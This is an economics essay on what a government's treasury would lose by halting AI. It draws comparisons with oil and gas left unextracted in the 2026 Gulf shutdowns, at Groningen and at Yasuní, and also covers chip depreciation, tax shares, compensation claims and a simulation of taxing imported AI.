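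A data centre can catch up on the work it missed during a halt only if its chips were idle some of the time beforehand. Suppose that the chips were busy 70% of the time before a one-year halt and that customers still want all the work they missed. If the chips then ran all the time, they could use the spare 30% to clear the backlog in two years and four months.

### How fast chips lose value

AI chips also age while they sit idle. How much this matters depends on how long the chips stay useful, which investors have argued about since 2025.

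Large technology companies spread the cost of their chips over about five or six years. Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, thinks two or three years would be more accurate. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, which would inflate their reported profits (Fortune, 2025). The investor Brightman makes a similar case in Fortune (2026), contrasting AI hardware with steel mills and railway tracks, which companies wrote off over 40 to 45 years.

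Nvidia replies that its customers base their four-to-six-year schedules on how long the chips actually last. But in 2025 Amazon shortened the life it assumes for some of its servers, while Meta lengthened its own estimate, according to the National Law Review. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer (Rajgopal, 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*).

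AI chips are durable. Zeoli (2026) points out in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Google rented out one type of chip for nine years after its launch and that Microsoft kept another for eight. At one American research centre, technicians replaced fewer than 1% of the AI chips a year. Zeoli adds that a chip earns most of its money early in its life.

Resale prices support that. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of what people can do with discarded chips, collected prices from eBay. By March 2026, a V100, released in 2018, sold for $60, a fall of 99.4%, and an A100 from 2020 sold for $1,900, a fall of 84.2%. On average, the A100 lost about 27% of its remaining value each year and the V100 nearly half. Few people buy used AI chips, though, and Rajgopal cautions that a specialised chip can be worth far more to the company using it than to any buyer. Lenders still seem wary. Reuters' *Nvidia's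 bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026) found that banks and investors valued the chips at less than Nvidia did.

Chip rents have recently risen, contrary to what pessimists expected. An H100 rented for $3.28 an hour, 22% more than a month earlier, because companies that couldn't get enough of the newest chips rented older ones. The rent had been as low as about $2.50 within the same month, so the increase may not last.

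The loss from idling a chip depends more on why chips are retired than on how long they last. If chips wore out through use, a year idle would add a year at the end of their lives, much as it does for oil left in the ground, and the oil field formula would apply. For a chip with six years of work left and rent falling by 30% a year, *r* is 5%, *g* is −30% and *w* is two-thirds, so the owner would lose 91% of the idle year's income. But most owners retire chips because better ones have arrived. Newer chips keep arriving during a halt, so idling a chip doesn't extend its working life, and the owner loses the full 100%, less the small saving in running costs. Even the 91% loss is larger than the 62% loss for an oil field with 20 years left and flat prices.

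The loss from a halt can depend heavily on the age of the chips. On the same assumptions, a new chip that sits idle for its first year loses more than a third of what it would have earned over six years, while a chip in its last year has little left to earn. The largest American technology companies spent about $342 billion on AI and data centres in 2025, according to Chen's *The Big AI State*, so much of their equipment is new. The value of equipment also directly affects tax revenue in places such as Loudoun County, Virginia, which tax it.

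A halt could also do lasting damage. Data centre operators have borrowed against their chips, and Chen warns that the chips' value could fall sharply if the operators' income suddenly stopped. An operator that went bankrupt during the halt might not pay tax afterwards. However, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) finds that a new data centre typically earns back its cost within a few quarters. If so, most operators could survive a year without income. That finding is hard to reconcile with lenders' caution about the chips, and it may apply more to large companies than to those that borrowed heavily to build.

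### How stored models age

A developer can store a model's weights for ten years and run the same model afterwards, but by then customers may be able to buy the same ability for less.

Cheaper hardware alone quickly lowers the price of a given AI ability. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) estimates that the cost of data centre chips per unit of computing power falls by about 30% a year, halving roughly every two years. If the price of an AI service followed the cost of hardware, work that brought in $100 million before a one-year halt would bring in $70 million after it. The price of a given ability should fall faster than that, because developers also find ways to get the same results with less computing. Customers' total bills may not fall, however. Chen quotes the analyst Advait Arun, who observes that the cost of each token is falling while the total cost of running AI rises, because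 each request uses more tokens.

Competition from free models can lower prices further. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable chips can run them. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (September 2026), from Ornn, a company that sells data on computing prices, compared eleven such models with eight that only their owners can run. For the same level of ability, the cheapest published model did a task for about a fifth of the cost. Before a halt, a developer whose model was ahead of every published model could charge for that lead. If published models caught up during the halt, the developer might have to cut its price by as much as 80% to win customers back.

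None of this has to happen if every developer stops at once. The best model in the world before the halt would still be the best after it, and its developer would only have to update it with recent events. If chip makers kept improving their products during the halt, the model would be cheaper to run than before. If the halt covered chip makers too, existing chips would become obsolete more slowly, since no better ones would replace them.

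Even if AI revenue resumes after a one-year halt, a government could lose more than one year's revenue. An oil field produces a fixed amount of oil, so oil left in the ground during a halt can be sold later, at a higher price if prices have risen. AI revenue grows mainly because companies build more and improve their models, and a general halt stops both. Suppose a government collects $100 million a year from AI and expects this to grow by 3% a year indefinitely. If a halt removes one year's revenue and growth then resumes from where it stopped, every later payment is also smaller than it would have been. At 5% interest, the total loss is worth $250 million today. If the industry soon returned to the size it would have reached without the halt, the loss would be closer to $100 million.

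Whether a government loses AI revenue or only postpones it depends partly on whether it is the developers' home country or only a host that taxes AI services. If a host country halts AI on its own, developers abroad keep improving their models. When the halt ends, businesses in the host country can buy the latest models, and revenue from AI services may soon return to its earlier path. The home country of a halted developer does not benefit in this way, because progress abroad has made that developer's model less valuable.

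## What happened when oil and gas stayed in the ground

In theory, a state that controls its oil can close the wells, wait, and sell the same barrels later. Gulf producers had to close wells in 2026, when a war blocked their shipping route. The Netherlands shut Europe's largest gas field while it still held a lot of gas, and Ecuador's voters decided to leave oil under a rainforest. In all three cases the state owned the resource or took most of the profit, so waiting should have been most affordable there.

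### The Gulf shutdowns of 2026

The war between the United States and Iran began on February 28, 2026, and Iran blocked the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage from the Gulf to the open sea. About 20 million barrels of oil a day had passed through it, roughly a quarter of the world's seaborne oil, according to International Monetary Fund (IMF) figures in IANS's *IMF sees Gulf economies shrink in 2026 as Hormuz closure bites* (2026). Producers that couldn't ship their oil closed wells. These shutdowns show what a sudden stop costs and how a treasury copes with it, but not whether a government would willingly give up oil revenue, because these governments didn't choose to stop.

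By the second week of June, producers had shut in about 11 million barrels a day, and the region had lost more than $80 billion in export revenue, Bousso (2026) reported in *Hormuz Reopening Could Trigger OPEC's Next Big Challenge*. That is about $60 for each barrel not exported. A few days later, Al-Monitor's *Explainer-Middle East oil and gas output will take months to fully recover* (2026) cited a higher International Energy Agency (IEA) figure of more than 14 million barrels a day. By mid-November, the IEA's total for oil lost to the market had reached 2.8 billion barrels, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Global Market Lost 2.8Bln Barrels of Oil Due to Middle East Crisis* (2026).

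How much a country lost depended heavily on whether it could export oil by another route. Kuwait has no pipeline that avoids the strait, while Saudi Arabia can pipe oil to the Red Sea and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) can pipe it to a port beyond the strait. The table's output figures are World Bank estimates from MEED's *Refinery and LNG damage to slow Gulf recovery* (2026), and its growth figures are the IMF's October forecasts. The last row combines the two years of growth.

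| | Kuwait | Saudi Arabia | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline around the strait | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fall in oil output, April to September 2026, in barrels a day | 1.2 to 1.5 million | 4.4 million | 0.3 million |
| Change in GDP, 2026 | −16.7% | −3.3% | −3.9% |
| Change in GDP, 2027 | +17.1% | +7.9% | +7.7% |
| GDP in 2027 compared with 2025 | −2.5% | +4.3% | +3.5% |

Saudi Arabia lost more oil than any other producer, up to 45% of its 2025 output, despite its pipeline. But it sent more than 60% of its exports through the Red Sea while prices were high. Oil prices almost doubled early in the war and later settled 20 to 40% above their old level. A country selling 60% of its usual exports would take in 20% more than before if the price doubled, but 22% less if the price rose by 30%.

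High prices could offset much less of Kuwait's loss. Rahman (2026) reports in *Kuwait to lift oil output to two million bpd within a week* that the country's output fell from about 2.6 million barrels a day to 573,000 in May. Even if Kuwait had sold all of that at double the old price, it would have earned only 44% of its former oil income.

#### How quickly the wells came back

In early June, Kuwait expected to restore nearly 70% of its output within six to eight weeks of the strait reopening, according to Offshore Engineer's *Kuwait Sees 70% Oil Output Recovery within Two Months of Hormuz Reopening* (2026). Two weeks later the United States and Iran had a framework agreement, and Kuwait planned to reach 2 million barrels a day within a week, but then the fighting resumed. In August, Arab Times' *Straits of Hormuz closure brings Kuwait oil exports to a standstill* (2026) reported that Kuwait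 was discussing a new export pipeline with Saudi Arabia and other Arab states.

By October 5 Kuwait was producing about 2 million barrels a day, roughly three-quarters of its pre-war output. In gCaptain's *Kuwait Oil Output at 75% of Prewar as Hormuz Transits Rise* (2026), the head of the state-owned Kuwait Petroleum Corporation attributed this to more tankers risking the passage through the Strait of Hormuz. Access to ships seems to have limited Kuwait's output more than the condition of its wells did. An analyst at the data firm Kpler had estimated in August that full recovery would take two to three months.

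The oil Kuwait did not extract is still in the ground, but its value today depends heavily on when Kuwait can sell it. The country holds about 6% of the world's oil reserves, enough for roughly a century at its pre-war rate of production. The deferral formula implies that if Kuwait extracted the missing barrels only at the end of that century, they would be worth almost nothing today.

Kuwait may not have to wait that long. The Texas wells in Anderson and colleagues' study were already producing as fast as the pressure allowed, but Kuwait was pumping 400,000 barrels a day less than its capacity of about 3 million. If it used that spare capacity, it would need less than two years to make up the roughly 250 million barrels it lost between April and September. At 5% interest and unchanged prices, a delay of that length would cost less than a tenth of the oil's value.

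#### The contest for customers

Prices might fall, because Kuwait's neighbours also want to make up for lost sales. Bousso expected all the Gulf producers to export as much as they could to repair their budgets. In April, the UAE had left OPEC, the exporters' group that limits its members' output. Saudi Arabia had profited from high prices while Iraq and Kuwait could hardly export, and Bousso doubted it could now persuade them to hold back. One analyst he cited thought supply could exceed demand by about 5 million barrels a day in the months after a full reopening.

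Producers elsewhere had won some of the Gulf's customers. Brazil, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Oman, Venezuela and the United States together raised output by 2.2 million barrels a day, offsetting 18% of the loss. By October, Gulf producers were competing to regain market share, according to Cyprus Mail's *Middle East oil producers battle for market share when Hormuz reopens* (2026), although shipping risks and high costs were keeping prices up.

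A long closure could do more lasting harm. In one scenario in the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, shipping through the strait stays dangerous and buyers adapt. The need for oil from that route falls from 20 million barrels a day to 8.5 million in 2030 and under 2 million by 2035, according to Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026). The IEA doesn't present this as a forecast, but the scenario shows how oil left underground can lose its buyers even though the oil itself doesn't deteriorate.

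#### How Kuwait paid its bills

Oil provides more than 90% of Kuwait's government revenue, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'No substitute'*. The government was already running a deficit before the war, which overlapped only the last month of the financial year that ended in March 2026. That year the government collected 16.5 billion dinars and spent 23.6 billion, according to Xinhua's *Kuwait's actual budget deficit widens 13.2 pct in 2025-2026 fiscal year* (2026). The deficit was about $23 billion.

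The following year looks far worse, with the rating agency S&P forecasting a deficit of 25.5% of GDP for the year to March 2027. S&P nevertheless kept Kuwait's credit rating at AA- because the state's investment authority holds liquid assets worth more than 600% of GDP (Arab News, *Kuwait's AA- rating holds firm despite oil export disruptions, S&P says*, 2026). Those assets could in principle cover a deficit of that size for over 23 years.

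Kuwait couldn't simply spend them, however. A law from 1976 kept the Future Generations Fund, the country's long-term savings, out of reach of the ordinary budget. On September 1, six months into the war, the government issued a decree that allows the treasury to borrow from the fund. Xinhua's *Kuwait allows borrowing from sovereign fund for state finances* (2026) describes two limits:

- A year's borrowing can't exceed the fund's average yearly return over the previous five audited years.
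- Total outstanding loans can't exceed 10% of the fund's net assets.

If the fund holds nearly all of the authority's assets and earns 5% a year, the treasury could borrow 30% of GDP a year, enough to cover the forecast deficit. But it would reach the second limit, 60% of GDP, after little more than two years, though the government could change the decree again. Kuwait's finance ministry has also sought a three-year bank loan of $4.25 billion, according to Zawya's *Kuwait's Ministry of Finance eyes $4.25bln loan*. The loan would cover less than a fifth of even the previous year's deficit.

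Kuwait therefore got through the shutdown on money from oil it had sold long ago. Its unsold oil helped less directly, as future revenue to repay the loans. The rating agency Fitch praised the state's foreign assets, which are larger relative to GDP than those of any other government it rates, but counted Kuwait's heavy dependence on oil as a weakness, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Fitch Affirms Kuwait at 'Aa-', Outlook 'Stable'* (2026). Iraq has no savings on that scale, and the IMF expects its economy to shrink by 16.0%, almost as much as Kuwait's.

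#### What the war did besides stopping exports

War damage makes it hard to tell how much of the loss came from the halt. Iran struck oil installations and desalination plants in Kuwait, and damage to energy facilities across the region cost tens of billions of dollars. The UAE lost little oil output, yet the IMF expects its economy to shrink by more than Saudi Arabia's, so the war must have hurt it in other ways. A government that chose to halt production could prepare for it and would keep its refineries intact, but it probably couldn't count on the high prices that helped Saudi Arabia.

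Crude exports have since recovered much faster than the rest of the industry. By the start of October, the Middle East's oil exports were close to their 2025 level, but in September its exports of refined products such as diesel were still less than half their pre-war level. gCaptain's *World Oil Market is Returning to Surplus as Gulf Exports Recover* (2026) reported that in November the IEA expected the world oil market to return to surplus before the end of the year, despite continued attacks on ships. Al-Anba's *الوطني الاقتصاد الكويتي يتعافى من الضغوط المبدئية المرتبطة بالصراع* (2026) reported that the National Bank of Kuwait found several of Kuwait's economic indicators back at or near their pre-war levels. The World Bank still expects the Middle East to produce about 1.5 million barrels a day less in 2027 than in 2025, mainly because of damaged refineries and gas plants.

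### Groningen

The Dutch minister of economic affairs could limit extraction from the Groningen gas field, but for years the government chose to let production continue. Shell and ExxonMobil jointly owned the company that ran the field, and a state company held a 40% share in the venture.

Gas extraction from the Groningen field in the Netherlands caused earthquakes. The strongest yet, of magnitude 3.6, damaged houses around the village of Huizinge on August 16, 2012. In January 2013 the mining regulator advised the economic affairs minister, Henk Kamp, to reduce production as quickly and as far as was realistic. Kamp ordered more research first, and output rose from about 48 billion cubic metres in 2012 to about 54 billion in 2013.

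A parliamentary inquiry into these decisions published its report, *Groningers before Gas*, in February 2023. The report concluded that the authorities and companies had persistently neglected the interests of Groningen's residents and given revenue and security of supply more weight than safety. It put the state's total income from the gas at about €364 billion and that of Shell and ExxonMobil at about €65 billion. The state, which was supposed to protect residents from the earthquakes, had therefore received roughly 85% of the money and stood to lose most from a cut in production.

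In 2013, the Dutch state received about €15 billion from gas, perhaps two-thirds of it from the Groningen field. Cutting the field's output by a fifth would have cost the budget about €2 billion a year. But the Netherlands could borrow for ten years at about 2%, so postponing €2 billion of gas income by five years, and later selling the gas at the same price, would have cost less than €200 million in present value.

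But that year the government was also preparing about €6 billion of spending cuts and tax rises to bring its deficit below the European Union's limit of 3% of GDP. Postponing gas income would have widened the deficit by the full €2 billion, because the deficit doesn't count the value of gas still in the ground. The prospect of receiving the money later would not have helped the finance minister meet the limit.

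The Dutch government had reasons besides revenue to keep Groningen producing. Millions of homes in the Netherlands, Germany and Belgium had boilers and cookers designed for its gas, which burns with less heat than most other gas. Early 2013 was cold, and a sharp cut could have left some of those homes short of gas. Still, the government cut output substantially within a few years, which suggests it could have started earlier.

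Another damaging earthquake, near the village of Zeerijp in January 2018, led the government to announce that it would close the field by 2030. It later brought the date forward, and regular production ended on October 1, 2023. A law made the closure permanent in April 2024.

The field still held about 450 billion cubic metres of recoverable gas, roughly a sixth of what it once contained. At €30 per megawatt-hour, that gas would sell for about €130 billion before costs. Shell and ExxonMobil also gave up their share, having agreed in 2018 not to claim compensation for gas left in the ground.

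The Dutch government closed the Groningen field permanently because extraction was dangerous, and resuming it would bring the danger back. The remaining gas will keep, but the state can't plan on selling it. In 2022, when Russia cut deliveries to Europe and gas cost several times as much as in 2013, the government still kept Groningen's output close to the minimum needed to keep the field available. As late as April 2024, the Senate delayed its vote on permanent closure because some members wanted to keep the gas as a reserve for emergencies.

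The state also incurred costs by producing gas for longer. After the inquiry, the government promised an extra €22 billion over 30 years for repairs, stronger houses and other support for Groningen. This will use up some of the revenue that seemed too valuable to give up in 2013.

### Yasuní

Ecuador asked other countries to pay it to keep some of its oil underground. In 2007 President Rafael Correa offered to leave about 850 million barrels beneath Yasuní National Park, part of the Amazon rainforest and home to Indigenous groups who avoid contact with outsiders. The oil made up around a fifth of the country's reserves. In return Correa asked for $3.6 billion over 13 years, a little over $4 a barrel and about half of what Ecuador expected to earn from extraction.

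A United Nations trust fund collected the money. By August 2013 it had received about $13 million, less than 0.4% of the target, although governments and others had promised more. Correa cancelled the offer, and the state oil company Petroamazonas began producing from the area in 2016.

The offer was hard to sell partly because oil left in the ground can still be extracted later. A donor who paid Ecuador to leave the oil alone in 2010 couldn't stop a later president from drilling in 2020. Ecuador promised refunds if it ever extracted the oil, but a government short of money might struggle to pay them. Correa had also talked openly about drilling if the money didn't come. Some possible donors also worried that other oil countries would ask for similar payments.

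Ecuador lost none of the Yasuní oil by waiting six years, but it missed a period of high prices. Brent crude, the main international benchmark, averaged over $100 a barrel from 2011 to 2013. In 2016, when the first oil came out of Yasuní, the average was about $44. The owner in Hotelling's model expects the price to rise while the oil stays in the ground, but in this case it fell by more than half.

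The campaign group Yasunidos asked for a referendum after Correa gave up the offer. The electoral authorities rejected many of its signatures, and the Constitutional Court did not allow the vote until 2023. On August 20 of that year, about 59% of voters chose to end extraction in the area, known as Block 43. By then the block was producing more than 50,000 barrels a day, over a tenth of the country's output. Most voters in Orellana, the province where the block lies, voted to continue production.

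Petroecuador, the state oil company, estimated that stopping production would cost the country $13.8 billion over 20 years. If that loss came in equal yearly amounts, its present value would be about $5.9 billion at a 10% interest rate, and investors were charging Ecuador more than 10% to borrow. Correa had asked foreign donors to pay half the oil's value in exchange for leaving it in the ground. This time, voters were agreeing to leave it there with no foreign donors offering to cover any of the loss.

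The court had given the government a year to withdraw. In early 2024 the new president, Daniel Noboa, suggested delaying the closure because the state needed money for its fight against criminal gangs. Petroecuador closed the first well in August 2024, as the court's deadline expired, and the government planned to close the rest of the 247 wells by the end of 2029. In March 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered Ecuador to carry out the voters' decision.

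Under the government's schedule, Block 43 would still be producing oil throughout 2026, three years after the vote. The war in the Gulf gave Ecuador another reason not to hurry, because it raised oil prices. State ownership hasn't sped up the closure either. Petroecuador has no private shareholders who might sue, but the government that must close the wells also receives the income from them.

### Did the value left behind make stopping easier?

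The argument that oil and gas left in the ground can be sold later seems to have made little difference to decisions about extraction. The Netherlands had the best opportunity to use it in 2013, when it could borrow cheaply and leave the gas for later, but its minister allowed production to rise. By the time the country closed the field, it had accepted that it would probably never sell the rest. Ecuador's voters also chose to give up the oil for good.

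Valuable oil and gas left underground can also make a halt harder to maintain. As long as the wells work, each budget crisis or jump in prices gives the government a new reason to use them again. Correa's donors had to consider that risk, and some Dutch senators saw the remaining gas as a reason to keep the field available.

Kuwait's experience gives more support to the idea that a government can afford to halt oil production because it can sell the oil later. Its output came back within months, and it may yet sell much of what it missed. But Kuwait didn't choose to halt, and it had savings worth six times its GDP, which most governments don't have. Being able to sell later should help most when a government chooses a short halt with a firm plan to resume, and none of the three governments did that.

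## Who owns the source and what share the treasury collects

The Dutch state had received roughly 85% of the money from Groningen, so it would also bear most of the cost of producing less. A government that halts AI usually gives up a much smaller share, because most AI companies belong to private shareholders and pay ordinary corporate tax. Some companies pay no corporate tax in the country where people use their products, because they are not yet profitable or because they report their profits elsewhere.

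### What the treasury loses per $100 of profit

Norway taxes oil profits twice. Company tax at 22% takes $22 of every $100 of profit. The oil company subtracts this payment before calculating a special petroleum tax of 71.8%, which takes $56 of the remaining $78. Norskpetroleum's official guide, *The petroleum tax system*, lists the combined rate as 78%. An American AI company owes 21% in federal tax, or $21 on the same profit.

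| Whose profit is lost | Treasury's loss per $100 | Owners' loss |
|---|---|---|
| Privately owned oil company in Norway | $78 | $22 |
| Profitable AI company in the United States | $21 | $79 |
| AI developer running at a loss | Nothing this year | Profits they expected in later years |
| Foreign AI supplier that books its profit abroad | Nothing in the country where customers use the AI | $100, less any tax at home |

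At these rates, halting an AI company that earns $371 in profit would cost the US Treasury as much tax as Norway would lose by halting oil production that earns $100 in profit.

The Norwegian figure leaves out what the state earns as an owner. If the oil company is Equinor, the state also has a claim on 67% of the $22 left after tax, which brings its loss to almost $93. If the state directly owns 30% of a field and private companies own the rest, it loses about $85. At the end of 2024 the state had direct stakes in 44 producing fields, according to Norwegian Petroleum.

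Norway also pays a large share of the industry's costs, because companies can deduct them from highly taxed profits. If a company with plenty of profit from other fields spends $100 million on a new platform, it can deduct the whole amount at once for the special tax and over six years for the company tax. It pays roughly $73 million less tax in the first year and $78 million less in total. A government that cancelled the platform would collect that $73 million and lose revenue only later, when the field would have started to generate tax. Closing a field that already produces oil reduces revenue immediately. If the closed field costs $10 million a year to maintain, an owner with profits elsewhere on the Norwegian shelf can deduct that too, and the treasury bears $7.8 million of it.

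The treasury's revenue depends on the size of the profit as well as the tax rate. In October 2025 Norway expected about NOK 303 billion in petroleum taxes and fees for 2026. By May 2026, after the Gulf war had raised prices, Norskpetroleum put the year's tax payments at about NOK 386 billion. At those prices, the same halt would have cost the treasury much more than under the October forecast.

The American figure leaves out state taxes and the tax that shareholders pay. If the company paid out the remaining $79 and its shareholders owed 15% on it, the treasury's loss would rise to about $33. A company with $100 of profit might also spend $100 on employing people, of which roughly a third goes to the government in tax. If the company dismissed its staff, the treasury would also lose that third for as long as they were out of work, but it would lose none of it if they moved straight to equally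 well-paid jobs. However, a company that quickly deducts the cost of its chips may owe much less than 21% of the profit it reports to shareholders.

Several leading developers have made no profit to tax. In June 2026, *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* described OpenAI as reportedly spending well over a dollar for every dollar of revenue, with consistent profits not expected until about 2029 or 2030. Pausing a loss-making activity can help the treasury. A developer that loses $100 on training this year can usually deduct the loss from later profits, which saves it $21 at a 21% tax rate. If a pause prevents the loss, the treasury may collect that $21. But the pause may also prevent later profits, and losing $100 of profit in four years would cost the treasury $21 then, or about $17 in present value at 5% interest.

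A foreign supplier's profit can go untaxed by the customer's government even when that profit is large. British and other European customers of OpenAI sign contracts with its Irish company or its American parent. A business customer also deducts the fee from its own taxable profit. When it stops paying $100 for AI, its taxable profit rises by $100, minus whatever the AI had been earning for it. Firms generally buy AI expecting it to earn more than it costs, so the customer's government probably loses some tax. The size of that loss depends on how useful the AI was to the customer, and would be the same if the supplier made no profit.

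### Ownership and the tax system

How badly a treasury needs the $78 depends on what other taxes it can collect, and governments of oil states often collect few. *Oil is Not a Curse* (Jones Luong and Weinthal, 2010) attributes this weakness to the ownership of the oil industry. It argues that mineral wealth does not by itself stop a government from building a good tax system.

Jones Luong and Weinthal compared Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Russia, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, which all have oil or gas and inherited similar institutions from the Soviet Union, but made different choices about who would own the industry. Kazakhstan turned to foreign private owners, while Azerbaijan's state kept ownership but not control. They conducted interviews and tracked how the five countries taxed and spent from the early 1990s to the mid-2000s. They also collected data on who owned the oil industry in other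 developing countries during the 20th century.

Ross (2015) reviews the research in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* and reports that oil weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry. Where private and foreign investors had a larger role, governments tended to have stronger fiscal institutions. One plausible reason is that a state can take money directly from a company it owns, but to collect it from private companies it needs workable tax rules and officials who can enforce them.

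In *The Myth of the Resource Curse*, the book's final chapter, Jones Luong and Weinthal explain that other researchers overlooked ownership because most had studied the period from the late 1960s to the early 1990s, when it varied little. Developing countries began a wave of nationalisations in the early 1960s, and within a decade more than three-quarters of their petroleum industries belonged to the state. Bargaining power also passed from foreign investors to host governments in those years, a shift known as the obsolescing bargain. A company can demand good terms before it invests, but it can't take its wells and pipelines with it if the government later raises taxes.

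AI weakens that bargain because the most valuable equipment in a data centre needs replacing every few years. A government that treats the owner badly keeps the building but may not get the next generation of chips.

Five countries are too few to settle whether ownership causes strong or weak institutions. Ross cautions that institutions can both shape a resource industry and be shaped by it, which makes cause and effect very hard to separate. For instance, a government that already has a capable tax service may be more willing to let private companies own the oil, in which case the strong institutions came before private ownership.

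Larger studies give mixed support. Khanna (2020), in *Does Oil Ownership Affect Institutions?*, examined 38 oil-rich developing countries between 1984 and 2005 and concluded that private ownership leads to better institutions than state ownership. Brunnschweiler (2009), in *Oil and Growth in Transition Countries*, studied 27 formerly socialist countries, where fully state-owned oil industries seemed to contribute most to economic growth, followed by those with domestic private owners. Only six of the 27 produced substantial amounts of oil, so she warned against generalising. Her result doesn't directly contradict Jones Luong and Weinthal, because an economy can grow quickly while its tax system stays weak. She also linked oil to more corruption and less democracy.

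Brückner, Bou Habib and Lokanc found that state ownership helps turn natural resources into economic development, particularly in countries with good policies and institutions. In Norway, which has both, the state owns much of the oil industry and still taxes wages and spending.

State ownership may also change how oil affects politics. From 1960 to 1979, autocracies with oil were as likely as those without it to become democracies. After 1979, those without oil were almost three times as likely to do so. Ross attributes the change to the nationalisations, which gave political leaders money that foreign companies had previously kept. AI in most countries resembles oil before the nationalisations, in that the industry may be very profitable but most of the profit never reaches the government.

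Governments also seem to become dependent on a new source of income gradually. Ross reports that high oil income over many years helps autocrats stay in power, but short-term changes have no consistent effect. He suggests that rulers may need several years of high revenue to set up ways of distributing the money. If AI revenue works similarly, halting AI could be easier for a government in the first few years of a boom than after it has committed the revenue to permanent spending programmes.

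Windfall income also tended to keep incumbents in office for longer in studies of local politics in Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and the United States. Private ownership does not remove this political benefit, since a mayor can spend taxes from a data centre as easily as those from an oil field. But a government with a broad tax system would find the income easier to replace if it were lost.

### When owners claim compensation

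When a government closes a company it owns, there are no outside shareholders to seek compensation. Private owners can seek it, and if they succeed, the government bears part of their loss. Germany settled with the utilities whose nuclear plants it forced to close. The oil company Rockhopper won an award against Italy, but the award was annulled in 2025. Shell and ExxonMobil had agreed not to claim compensation for the gas left in the ground at Groningen.

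Compensation can wipe out the advantage of a low tax rate. Suppose the government taxes profit at a rate *t* and has to compensate the owners for a share *c* of what they lose after tax. Each $100 of lost profit then costs the treasury:

cost = $100 × [*t* + *c* × (1 − *t*)]

| Share of the owners' loss compensated | US AI company taxed at 21% | Norwegian oil company taxed at 78% | Foreign AI supplier paying no local tax |
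|---|---|---|---|
| None | $21 | $78 | $0 |
| Half | $60.50 | $89 | $50 |
| All | $100 | $100 | $100 |

A government that had to compensate an American AI company for 72% of its loss would lose as much in total as Norway loses on oil without paying any compensation. With full compensation, the tax rate no longer affects the government's total loss. A government that had never collected revenue from a foreign supplier would bear the same $100 loss as one that had taxed its industry heavily for years.

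The formula treats compensation as tax-free and assumes that everyone agrees on the lost profit. For AI, the second assumption is doubtful. A developer that spends more than it earns has no current profit to claim. It could instead claim the money it spent on a data centre, the data centre's loss in value, or the profits it expected to make in the 2030s. Investors pay high prices for AI companies because they expect large profits later, so a claim based on those expectations could be enormous, even though the company might never have earned those profits.

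An AI investor would probably have the strongest claim if a government had approved a particular data centre, promised it favourable treatment and then closed it. A safety rule that applied to every developer would be harder to challenge, because no owner could easily argue that the government had singled it out. A temporary pause would leave the company with its buildings and model weights, so the owner might be able to claim only for the delay. The delay would still account for most of the loss, because chips become obsolete while idle.

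The wording of any promise or contract could affect the cost to the government as much as the halt itself. If a data centre's permit reserved the government's right to suspend AI, the owner would have less reason to expect compensation for a halt. But the government might have to offer investors lower taxes in return for accepting that risk.

A finance ministry may not know the cost of a halt for years. Rockhopper's award turned out not to be final, and a settlement depends on what both sides will accept. Ministers deciding whether to halt AI would have to consider both a guaranteed loss of tax revenue and claims that might come to nothing or cost several times as much.

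### A simulation of foreign-owned AI

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, by Leonard Wossnig, a computer scientist at University College London, examines how a country that imports AI could tax it, using Britain as the example. The simulation has 2,000 households, a business sector, a government and foreign owners, and it records every payment as income for someone else.

Robots gradually take over about 95% of routine tasks, and AI takes over about 99% of tasks that require more education. The AI's foreign owner charges a licence fee equal to a quarter of the value produced in the part of the economy that does this more educated work. When this process ends, the country pays about 13% of its output abroad in fees every year.

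Wossnig compared several taxes. The robot tax applies to income from machines inside the country. The digital levy applies to the value that AI produces there, including the licence fee. The withholding tax takes part of that fee as it leaves the country, and the government distributes the revenue to residents.

| Policy | Revenue from businesses and AI, % of output | Share of the country's capital in foreign hands |
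|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax only | 0.0 | 69% |
| Robot tax of 15% | 1.5 | 64% |
| Digital levy of 10% | 3.7 | 51% |
| Withholding tax of 30%, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |
| Robot tax and digital levy, with AI servers in the country | 5.2 | 48% |

Corporate tax raised almost nothing because businesses deducted the licence fee from their profits, and competition drove the remaining profit on machines close to zero. The digital levy didn't depend on reported profit, so it raised 3.7% of output wherever the servers were.

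The owner could still avoid some of the tax by recording the fee in another country. When Wossnig allowed this under a combination of taxes, revenue fell from about 7.6% of output to 5.3%. In another test, the owner responded to the taxes by supplying less AI, and total output fell to about four-fifths of what it would have been without them. Revenue barely changed as a share of output, so the treasury collected less in total.

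These results depend on the size of the licence fee, which Wossnig assumed. The fee could shrink if free models competed with the foreign owner's, and then there would be little left to tax. It could also grow if customers became more dependent on one supplier. The 30% withholding tax is higher than tax treaties usually permit. Britain's digital services tax is 2% of a company's revenue, so its rate isn't comparable with the simulated 10% levy on value.

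The figures for foreign ownership are less reliable than the ranking of the taxes. In the main version of the model, the foreign owner can spend its fees only on assets in the importing country, so it steadily buys up the economy. In a version where it takes all its income home as goods, its share of the country's capital falls to zero. But if foreign AI owners came to hold most of a country's businesses, they could respond to a halt by cutting investment well beyond the AI industry.

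Wossnig's results suggest how much more a halt would cost a government once it taxed imported AI, although Wossnig did not simulate a halt. A country with an annual output of $3 trillion would collect about $111 billion a year from the tax, compared with almost nothing from the industry otherwise. That is $28 for every $100 of licence fees paid abroad, while the United States collects $21 on every $100 of corporate profit.

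The choice of tax also affects who would object to a halt. Revenue from the digital levy goes to the treasury, so the finance ministry would be the first to notice its loss. The withholding tax raises slightly more, and the government pays that money out to residents. If a halt ended those receipts, the budget would be no worse off, but every household would lose a regular payment and know the halt was the cause.

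### Governments as shareholders

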